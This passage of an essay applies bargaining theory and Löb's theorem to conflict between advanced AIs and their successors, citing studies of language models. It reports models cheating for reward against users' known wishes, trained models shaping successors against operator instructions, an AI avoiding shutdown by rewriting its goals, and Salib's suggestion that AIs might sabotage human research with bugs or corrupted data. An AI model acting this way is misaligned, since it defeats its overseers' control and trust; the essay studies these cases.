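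Three of the six models nevertheless often criticized the work of people who wanted only appreciation. One of them respected this wish 65% of the time. When Kwon adjusted that model's internal activity in a direction related to the sender's intent, the figure rose to 98%. The other three models already respected the wish 82% to 93% of the time. These were mild everyday cases, but they show that a model can contain information about what someone wants and still fail to use it.

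A model may fail to act on information it has even when no human wishes are involved. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three failures by a model that had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small maze. Each time, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. Doing so gained it nothing, so a failure to act on information does not always indicate a conflicting goal.

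These studies count against Loosemore's fifth premise. OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of early 2025, repeatedly acted against intentions it could describe. It was also a neural network, which is closer to the designs Loosemore favoured than to the logical ones he blamed. But the studies do not show that these models have stable goals of their own, like the Nanny's. According to METR, the models cheat because training rewards high scores, which they can often get by cheating.

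### Disasters that are not mistakes

Suppose the Nanny foresees that a wiring fault will burn down its largest dopamine factory in March, and that by December every living person will be strapped to a bed with a drip in one arm. It prevents the fire, because a fire would leave people without dopamine, but it orders more beds because its goal doesn't count strapping people to them as bad. If its designers make it more intelligent without changing its goal, it becomes more likely to succeed at both preventing the fire and strapping everyone to a bed.

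Anyone who argues that a superintelligence would foresee a catastrophe and therefore avoid it must show that the catastrophe would be bad by the agent's own goals. The agent's destruction would usually be bad by that standard, since it could no longer work towards its goals. A war that wrecked what it valued would also be bad, although the agent might still fight it. Human extinction would be bad for the agent only if its goals depended on people in some way.

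## Foreseeing a costly conflict and still entering it

Some people doubt that superintelligent agents would ever fight each other, because war destroys things that both sides could have used. They argue that two sufficiently rational agents would instead work out who would probably win and divide the prize accordingly. If the agents disagreed about the odds, they could fight a tiny or simulated war and treat its result as binding. They might also merge into a new agent that pursued both sets of goals, giving more weight to those of the side that would have done better in a war.

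States face a similar choice, yet they still fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) accepted that rational leaders can almost always find a settlement that both sides would prefer to war, and asked what could prevent them from reaching it.

### Why a better bargain almost always exists

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 10. If A would win 60% of the time, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A on average and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both sides do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p, and the costs of war are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, and its width is the sum of the two costs.

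The fact that both sides expected to gain from a war therefore doesn't fully explain why they fought. Suppose A expects to gain 50 by fighting and B expects to gain 30. Both would do better with a settlement that gives A 60 and B 40.

The argument assumes that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. An agent that preferred a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half might reject every split. Fearon thought few leaders had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI might have them, since under the orthogonality thesis an intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

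### When one side knows something the other does not

Now suppose that A is either strong, and would win a war 80% of the time, or weak, and would win 60%. Only A knows which. War is worth 70 to a strong A and 50 to a weak one. B makes a single offer, which A accepts if it is at least as good as war. Otherwise, A goes to war.

| B offers A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | A accepts and B keeps 30 |
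| 50 | A accepts and B keeps 50 | A fights and B gets 10 on average |

Offering 70 guarantees peace and leaves B with 30. If q is the probability that A is weak, offering 50 gives B an average of 50q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 40q. This is more than 30 when q is above 50%, so B risks war whenever it thinks A is more likely to be weak than strong.

If B thinks A is 75% likely to be weak, it expects the gamble to yield 40 on average and to lead to war one time in four. When war comes, A gets 70 on average and B gets 10, although both would have preferred a 75–25 split. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, calls this kind of choice a risk-return trade-off and distinguishes risks from mistakes. B has not made a mistake here. Its estimate may be perfectly calibrated, and over many such disputes gambling would earn it more than always offering 70.

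Better information would make such wars rarer. If B were 95% sure that A was weak, its gamble would end in war only one time in twenty. But a more intelligent A might also be better at hiding its strength.

A strong A would like to tell B that it is strong. But a weak A would say the same to get 70 instead of 50, so B learns nothing from the claim. Fearon found this problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

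A state can make a warning more believable by taking a risk that a less determined state would not take, such as mobilising troops, but the mobilisation may itself cause the war.

A country can lose a military advantage by revealing it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a plan for exploiting them. Explaining the plan might have persuaded the Russians to compromise, but it would also have helped them counter it.

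Two sides may have the same information but reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated for them. Fearon attributes this to bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well an agent can reason, and does not count it as a fully rational cause of war. A superintelligence would have such limits too, and a war against another superintelligence might be one of the hardest things it ever tried to forecast.

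### When neither side can trust a promise

Rational agents can fight even when they know everything about each other. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Dealing with each other repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who is betrayed dies and cannot retaliate.

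In the dispute over 100, suppose that war costs each side 10 and that A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first, 45% if B does, and 60% if they attack at the same time. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 65, and B only if A gets at most 55. No split satisfies both, even though both would prefer a 60–40 split to a war in which they attack at the same time. Peace fails in this way whenever the advantage of striking first, here 30, is larger than the combined costs of war, here 20. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare and that smaller ones matter mainly by narrowing the bargaining range.

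He considers shifts in power more important. Suppose A and B must divide a prize of 100 this year and another next year. They can fight once, at a cost of 10 each, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win 30% of the time this year but 90% next year. If B fights now, it expects 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130. If B waits, A can demand the whole prize next year, because war will then be worth nothing to B. So B attacks, because even if A gave it everything this year, it would end up with only 100.

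A and B would both prefer a deal that gave B 70 each year. B would get 140 instead of the 130 it expects from war, and A would get 60 instead of 50. But next year A would gain by breaking the deal. Fearon points out that B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion.

Takeoff could produce much larger shifts in power than any in the history of states. An AI that foresaw a rival pulling ahead would have B's reason to attack early, or to hurry to build a more capable successor. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. A fast-improving AI could try to avoid one by slowing down, but this would work only if its rivals could verify the slowdown.

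Fearon also considers whether wars happen because some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing. States can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. If A and B drew lots for an indivisible prize, with a 60% chance for A, both would expect more than they would from war. However, if A lost, it would have nothing, while war would still be worth 50 to it, so the lottery works only if A can commit beforehand to accepting the result.

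### Which causes greater capability would remove

Clifton examines whether artificial general intelligences (AGIs) could escape these problems. AGIs might be much better than states at proving facts about themselves and making promises others can trust.

In the example with a strong or weak A, proof alone would be enough to prevent war in either case. A strong A would prove its strength and get 70. B would then infer that an A that offered no proof was weak, and would offer it 50.

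If the proof would reveal a dangerous secret, as in Japan's case, the agents could make copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a bargain. Clifton cites a 2022 result with Anthony DiGiovanni that agents that can disclose information on agreed conditions and bind themselves to agreements always have some equilibrium in which nothing is wasted. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

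AGIs could make a treaty trustworthy by jointly building a new AI whose goal is to carry it out. Game theorists study a simpler kind of commitment, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that a pair of programs is in equilibrium when neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For example, a program might cooperate only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, they cooperate even in a game played only once, and neither can gain by cheating. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such early designs brittle because they require the code to match exactly. An extra blank line in one program could prevent cooperation.

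AIs might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even if they know how to become more transparent, the work may take so long that the first AI to do it falls dangerously behind. Clifton considers this most plausible early in a takeoff that involves several AIs.

Some facts may also be too complicated to prove. To find out how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight, its rival might have to run simulations of its behaviour in many situations that take a lot of computing power. People who doubt that AIs could prove their intentions add that an AI could hand over false code, so the rival would need to verify that the code it had read controls the weapons.

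Partial progress could make matters worse. If agents get better at making binding commitments before they get good at everything else peace requires, they may make more threats and carry out more of them.

Greater capability also does not remove a taste for conflict. If A and B in the original example each value a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to themselves, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If they value the other's losses as much as their own gains, only the 60–40 split is left, and they have no reason to prefer it to war. Clifton warns that training could produce such preferences if developers select AIs for beating their opponents, because an AI can then do well by harming the others.

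The case that superintelligent agents never fight is fairly strong when the agents are mature, can inspect each other and have no desire for conflict. It is much weaker during takeoff, and even mature agents may have inherited promises made at a less capable stage.

### Racing to make commitments

Mature agents could still face what Clifton calls incompatible commitments, where agents bind themselves to demands that cannot all be met. The two AIs in Kokotajlo's story about punishing bullies did this. They might use different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, with one AI treating any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which can recommend a different split.

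*The Commitment Races problem* concerns consequentialists, Kokotajlo's term for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. He describes them as both bullies and cowards because they make threats when threats will work and give in when resisting would be worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away their steering wheel forces a consequentialist opponent to swerve.

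The advantage goes to the agent that commits before learning what the other will do, even if the other acted first. An agent can give in only to demands it knows about or can predict, so thinking longer about a rival can be a disadvantage.

Suppose again that A would win 60% of the time. If A binds itself to fight unless it gets 68, and B learns this while still free to choose, B accepts 32, because war is worth only 30 to it. If instead B binds itself to fight unless it gets 48, and A learns this while still free to choose, A accepts 52. If both bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, they go to war, because their demands add up to 116 and there is only 100 to divide.

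Both A and B can foresee this war. B could study A before deciding, but if A bound itself in the meantime, B would get only 32. If B binds itself now, it gets 48 if A is still free and 30 if A is already bound. On average, B does better by binding itself now unless it thinks the chance that A is already bound is more than about 89%. The same threshold applies to A.

If B expects A to reason this way, B should become more confident that A has already bound itself, and may yield. But A can make the same guess about B, so neither can be sure which will yield.

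Kokotajlo considers the objection that an AI foolish enough to commit early would also fall for other foolish arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but would not rely on it. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI could change its own code to commit itself far more firmly than a person can, and that some AIs might be hard to retaliate against. He is not certain the problem is a big one, and he does not claim that disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome.

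Others reply that truly rational agents would avoid such races. They could adopt a policy of never rewarding threats, and rivals who knew this would have no reason to threaten them. An agent with this policy would not be a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, because it would sometimes fight when giving in would have better consequences.

Refusing to reward threats is a good policy as long as rivals learn of it in time. A rival that has already committed to a threat will carry it out anyway. Two agents with this policy can also disagree about what counts as a threat.

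Clifton mentions a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents with different ideas of fairness. Each agent sometimes accepts a demand it considers unfair, but refuses often enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. Suppose B considers a 60–40 split in A's favor fair, A insists on 65, and going to war is worth 50 to A on average. If B accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time and fights otherwise, A averages just under 60. A therefore has no reason to exaggerate, but if it sincerely believes 65 is fair, they still go to war about a third of the time.

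Agents could also agree in advance on what to do if their commitments clash, such as starting a second round of bargaining under different rules. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* mentions safe Pareto improvements, which restrict commitments in ways guaranteed to leave no party worse off. Clifton also suggests giving an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against what its overseers really value. If a rival carried out the harmless threat, little would be lost.

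It is uncertain whether the AIs people build will use such methods. An AI could learn cruder bargaining habits from human examples or from training against weak opponents, and make binding commitments before it learned better habits. It could also put off thinking about its rivals' likely demands until it had settled on a good way to bargain, but only if it recognised the danger early.

### Experiments with language models

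Researchers have recently studied how language models fight and bargain in simple games. These models are far less capable than a superintelligence, and in most of the games they could not inspect each other's code or make binding commitments. The results therefore provide little evidence about the methods Clifton's hopeful case depends on.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had two copies of the same model choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. Each did best by attacking an opponent that did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while the opponent attacked. Peace was better for both than a mutual attack. A game ended after any attack or after ten peaceful periods, a limit the models were not told about. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of conditions, for 320 games in all.

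| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, able to exchange messages | 42.5% |

When the game had a known length, foresight contributed to war. The models' written reasoning often worked backwards from the end. In the last period, no agent has a future peace to protect, so each expects an attack then and has a reason to attack in the period before, and so on back to the start. The models may only have been repeating arguments from game theory textbooks, and Chupilkin cautions that their behavior depends on their training and instructions.

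Messages reduced war even though they were not binding. How often models keep such promises varies greatly. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracked announced commitments over ten rounds of several games. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, a GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and 5% in the last. In a game about diners splitting a restaurant bill, it broke about 97% on average.

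Models also differ in how aggressively they play. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous. A forecast about conflict between AIs may therefore depend on the particular models involved as well as their capability.

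In ordinary trade, models usually reach a deal. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents bargain for about seventy people, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with 320 trials for each model. The buyer could always afford more than the seller needed, and in each condition between 97.5% and 100% of trials ended in a deal.

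Knowing more about the opponent was a disadvantage in these trials. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the seller got 29% of the available gain and the buyer got 70%, although game theory predicts that the informed side should do better. The informed side also tended to mislead the other but did not benefit from it. This resembles Kokotajlo's claim that learning about a rival can be harmful, but the cause seems simpler. The uninformed side opened with ambitious demands, and the informed side moved towards them. A better bargainer might not make this error.

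Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained models to earn more from bargaining. The models struck better deals but became less honest. When both sides were trained together, their combined gains fell.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether information helps agents agree. They gave ten leading models different amounts of information about each other in several kinds of market. In one, a buyer and a seller exchanged a limited number of messages about a price. In GPT-5.1's four-message negotiations, the two sides agreed 70% of the time when told only whether a profitable deal existed, and 93.3% of the time when told each other's exact limits. But the deals became far less equal, with their average score falling from 0.84 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 is an even split.

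Exact information made agreement less likely in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one final price. When traders knew everyone's exact limits, instead of only how the buyers and sellers ranked, sellers demanded more and most buyers offered less. Many profitable trades failed because the buyer's offer was below the seller's price. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains with the rankings and 64.1% with the exact limits.

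These traders were in much the same position as agents that commit themselves before hearing each other's demands. Even with full information about the stakes, they did not know what the others would ask for, and having that information led them to ask for more. In the two-sided bargaining, where models could answer each other, longer conversations often helped. With exact information, Claude Opus 5.5's average score for equal deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

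## Whether an AI would foresee the risk in building a smarter successor

An AI's most dangerous rival may be its own successor, a more capable AI that it builds or becomes by changing itself. If the successor has different goals, it may take resources from the AI that made it or shut that AI down. People who build AI run a similar risk, and many of them have recognized it and gone ahead anyway. An AI would have to decide from much the same position because, by Vinge's principle, it cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do.

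### Approving a design without knowing its actions

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about an intelligent system, especially one much like yourself, when you cannot predict exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way when they decided to run the program against Kasparov.

An agent that cannot predict a smarter successor's thoughts has the same problem with its own future thoughts. A chess program that decides to think for another minute cannot predict what it will find, or it would not need the minute. But it must expect to spend the minute trying to win. If it expected to look for ways to lose, it would move at once. Arbital calls an agent reflectively stable if it wants to think the way it already does.

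*New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises work on this problem by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They argued that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the best expected result, does not fit this problem, because the agent would have to know what its successor will do to work out the result of building it in detail. They turned instead to agents that rely on formal proofs, because a proof can cover every action a successor might take without listing any of them. They thought real AI systems were unlikely to act only on proofs, but they knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

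### Löb's theorem

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that act only when they can prove the action achieves their goal. Each agent may build another of the same kind, which may build another. Researchers call the study of such agents the theory of tiling agents, because the agents repeat like tiles across a floor.

Suppose that agent A will press a button only if it can prove, in a proof system called T, that pressing it is safe. A wants to build a faster agent, B, which will follow the same rule but will meet buttons that A has never seen. A would like to reason as follows:

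1. B will press a button only if T proves that the button is safe.
2. If T proves that a button is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore, B will press only safe buttons.

B's design guarantees the first premise. But A must prove the second premise in T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. It applies to any proof system strong enough to express basic arithmetic and facts about its own proofs. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if the system proved it, then the system can already prove the statement. In symbols, with □P for "T can prove P" and ⊢ for "proves":

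If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T can prove L, then P is true." Assume that T can prove □P → P, and suppose that T can prove L. T can then also prove that it can prove L, by checking the proof. From these two results T can prove P, and by the assumption P is then true. So if T can prove L, P is true, which is what L states. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves L, and from L it proves P.

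To use the second premise for every button, A would have to prove in T that if T proves a button safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every button is safe, including one that A knows will set off a bomb. T would therefore be inconsistent and could prove anything. A could limit the premise to buttons it has already proved safe, but then it would have done B's work in advance.

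A can avoid the contradiction by using a stronger system than B does. If A assumes everything in T and also that whatever T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But A cannot prove that its own stronger system is sound, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose A starts with ten assumptions of this kind, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true. Its first successor can have nine, the next eight, and after ten generations no agent can approve another. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes this result, known as the Löbian obstacle, as a sequence of agents with weaker and weaker logical theories. This weakening conflicts with the goal of building more intelligent successors.

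### Ways round the obstacle

A could avoid the problem by not letting B act, an option the mathematician Nik Weaver considers in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). B would only look for proofs, and A would check each one before acting. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, and A needs no general trust in B. But A has to approve every action, which would be slow if B had millions of decisions to make. Weaver also proposes a solution that lets B act, using a non-standard logic of what an agent is entitled to assert.

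The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* suggests that an agent can simply believe its logic is reliable, without proving it inside that logic. The agent could then trust anyone else's proofs in the same logic. A commenter replied that the logic and the added belief together make a new system, in which the agent can trust the old logic but not the new system itself. On that view, the agent can delegate to subordinates that use the old logic, but it still cannot vouch for a successor that shares all its beliefs.

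Stronger mathematical assumptions also help. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) programmed a computer proof system to move from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself. To justify the step, they assumed that a large cardinal exists, an infinity so big that standard mathematics cannot prove there is one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can make self-referential statements, and offers two that avoid this.

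A more natural solution is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

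In the simplest case Demski and colleagues consider, an agent chooses its responses to all situations at once. It gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have chosen the same behaviour directly. This case doesn't show whether an agent can trust its future decisions, because the agent has already made them all. In a more realistic case, the agent makes each decision when it comes up, and knows in advance only the rule it will use. They prove that it still has no reason to rewrite itself, under some strong assumptions. For example, it must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before finding it. They call these results sketches. The results concern an agent that keeps its own way of deciding, which is an easier case than a successor with a new design.

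Computer science sets another limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) argues that no program can certify, for every possible modification of an agent, whether it is an improvement. This is related to Rice's theorem, which rules out general methods for deciding almost any question about what programs do. But an AI does not need a general method, because it can ignore the modifications it cannot assess and choose among the rest. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise aims only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

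An AI that cannot prove its successor safe can still estimate how likely the successor is to share its goals, as people do when they build AI. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't stop an AI from building successors.

### Salib's argument that AIs would hold back

Many people expect an AI to build or become something smarter as soon as it can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

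Salib (2024), a law professor, replies in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the usual reasons for fearing AI should also make AIs fear their successors. Those reasons are that a capable AI can have almost any goal, that most goals give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and that nobody knows how to give it the right goal. Salib argues that they still hold when the builder is an AI.

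Being able to copy its own goal into a successor may not give an AI an advantage, because the two could still end up competing. Suppose developers trained an AI by giving it a point for every paperclip it made. If the AI trains a successor in the same way, the successor gets points only for paperclips it makes itself. The two then compete for metal, and the successor is better at competing.

The AI could avoid this by having itself and its successor earn points in a shared account, but it may not care about the points. If it learned to make paperclips by bending wire, it may have come to value bending wire for its own sake. Its successor might discover that casting molten metal earns more points, and come to value casting. The developers would be pleased with the extra paperclips, but the powerful successor would be using up metal that the first AI wanted to bend.

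Researchers have observed AI systems learning the wrong goal. Salib describes an AI that earned points for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI that wanted to copy its real goal into a successor would first have to find that goal among the billions of numbers in its own network, which people cannot yet do.

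Exact copies would have the same goal, but that goal might be to maximise the metal that "I" bend, and "I" would refer to a different machine in each copy. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

Whether an AI would hold back from building a smarter successor depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning the improved version with its own goals.

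| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Recognising risk, improving, aligning | Wait until it has solved alignment |
| Recognising risk, aligning, improving | Wait until it can do both |
| Improving, recognising risk, aligning | Improve at first, then stop until it has solved alignment |
| Improving, aligning, recognising risk | Improve without stopping |
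| Aligning first, then the others in either order | Improve as soon as it can |

Salib considers the order in the top row the most likely, because almost anyone can understand why a smarter machine with different goals is dangerous, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

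This argument assumes that an AI able to recognise the risk will act on it. Salib mentions that GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear a more capable one. But o3 cheated even though it could explain that this went against the user's wishes. Similarly, an AI that can explain Salib's argument could still build a successor.

### Objections to Salib

**The AI may solve alignment.** Salib finds this possibility reassuring because it would mean that people would soon solve alignment too. If AIs could align their successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI, which people can already do. But an AI's version of the problem may be easier than ours, because its goal may be much simpler than human values and it can experiment on copies of itself.

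An AI might also become more capable without retraining, by running on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is less risky for the AI, but replies that it might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. An AI that rented more computers would attract less attention.

**An AI may improve itself in small steps that it can check.** In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a system to supply a proof with every change it makes to itself. This could work well for a property that programmers can define exactly, such as never deleting a certain file, but it is harder to define what it means to keep caring about bent wire.

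In an online version of his argument, Salib notes that an AI whose goals had drifted would not want to change back. He doubts that it could catch the drift in time unless it could read its own network. Leaving the old version in control until the new one had passed its tests would be one partial safeguard.

Small risks also add up over many steps, as they do over many dangers, and some steps may alter the checks themselves. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that when an AI revises the process that selects its successors, it must re-establish any earlier guarantees. Experience cannot fully settle whether such changes are safe, because, as Demski and colleagues observe, an agent that changes itself permanently will never have seen all the consequences.

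**An AI may not care about its successor's goals.** An AI that wants only to finish today's task has no reason to care what a later system does. An AI that wants to follow its developers' instructions will build a successor if they ask for one. Salib's argument covers neither case. He also excludes tools that lack any model of their own goals, although he considers it a serious danger that people might use such tools to improve AI.

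This last objection seems the strongest, because it holds even if only a few AIs are willing to build successors. If nine in ten refuse, the next generation will still come from the tenth.

### When an AI would build anyway

Suppose an AI values the status quo at 60, a successor that shares its goals at 100, and one that doesn't at 0. If the successor shares its goals with probability p, building it is worth 100p on average, so the AI builds it only if p is above 60%.

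Now suppose a rival will build a successor anyway, so waiting is worth only 20 and the threshold falls to 20%. An AI that puts p at 40% would refuse to build in the first case and go ahead in the second, even though in both cases it foresees a 60% chance of losing everything it values if it builds.

Salib notes that a race of this kind may have two stable outcomes. Suppose that A and B each put p at 40%, so building is worth 40 to each of them whatever the other does. Waiting is worth 60 to A if B also waits but only 20 if B builds, so A does best to match B's choice. If A is unsure what B will do, it should wait as long as it thinks the chance that B will build is below 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the players can reach the better outcome, in which both wait, if they have enough confidence in each other.

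Salib hopes that AIs could gain this confidence by showing each other their code, and that there would be few of them at first. The AIs would still have to worry about human developers. He suggests that AIs might hold back human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. He presents this as a way AIs might save humanity from superintelligence, but developers would have good reason to fear any AI that sabotaged their work.

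An AI can also overestimate p, especially for its first successor, and build when it would have done better to wait.

### Changing its own goals on purpose

So far, the AI has treated a change of goals as a loss, which is usually right. An AI that wants paperclips will judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and reject it. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI might deliberately alter its goals if it expects the change to serve its present goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see what its goals are.

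In one story, programmers become afraid of a paperclip-making AI and may turn it off. The AI could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break its promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and the programmers' wishes. It will make fewer paperclips than if it were free to do as it liked, but far more than if they turned it off.

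An AI that keeps its old goal and only acts as though it had a new one will be found out if others can look inside it. Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you, and then destroy everything you value, unless you really change what you want. An AI that could fool the scanner would rather do that than change its goal, so an apparent change of goals is reassuring only if people can verify it. A verified change makes the AI's promises binding, and it could do the same for the threats in a commitment race.

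An AI can lose everything it originally wanted through a series of changes, each of which it foresaw and chose. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each changes its goals to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

Suppose the paperclip maker expects 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks if it fights, or 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips if it gives in. Its new goals give each product half weight, so fighting is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150. It gives in and from then on helps rid the universe of paperclips, which is the worst possible result by its original goal.

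The AI could have prevented this by also resolving, when it made the first change, never to accept a later change that was worse by its original goal. But an ally who saw this condition might trust the AI less, because the old goal would still control what it could become.

An AI faces the most pressure to change its goals when many AIs with the same technology compete to survive and cannot agree to limit the competition. If others prefer to deal with an AI that cares more about its allies, each AI gains by giving up a little more of its original goal. Miller and colleagues think the survivors might end up with nearly identical goals, chosen for their effect on other agents. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not have this reason to change its goals.

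These cases conflict with a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. They are consistent with the weaker claim that a suitable environment exists for nearly every combination. An AI might therefore come to value human wishes because people could inspect it and switch it off, and continue to value them after it became too powerful to stop. People would have to require it to value their wishes while they could still stop it.

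### What language models do with a successor

Language models now do much of the programming for their successors, and researchers have started to test what these models would do with more influence. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model helps decide what its successor will be like. Models without special training left that decision to the human operator 96% of the time and made the successor a continuation of themselves 4% of the time.

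The researchers also trained versions to identify with something such as their network's weights, their model family or their goals. When a successor could carry on what a version identified with, that version made the successor a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instruction. In another scenario, models decided how much of the successor's training data would promote each kind of identity. The versions trained to have a particular identity raised the share promoting that identity to half the data in 67% to 88% of responses.

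The ordinary models showed little sign of caring whether a successor continued them, much as the third objection to Salib would suggest. The specially trained models did seem to care, and they tried to shape the successor. Salib expects an AI that cares to wait until it has solved alignment before building a successor. These figures concern what kind of successor a model would make, so they do not show whether it would ever refuse to make one.

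A model's choice may also come from its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests models on questions based on popular writing about AI safety. In one answer option, adapted from *AI 2027*, the model secretly gives its successor its own values while making it appear to follow the official specification. The paper argues that training on writing about badly behaved AI can lead models to behave badly, and that writing about well-behaved AI can have the opposite effect. A model that refused to build a successor might have worked out the danger itself, or it might be repeating an argument like Salib's.

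ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply during 2026 rather than plateauing, but Salib predicted a plateau only if AIs had a say in whether to train the next model. People still make that decision, and in the successor test ordinary models nearly always left it to them.
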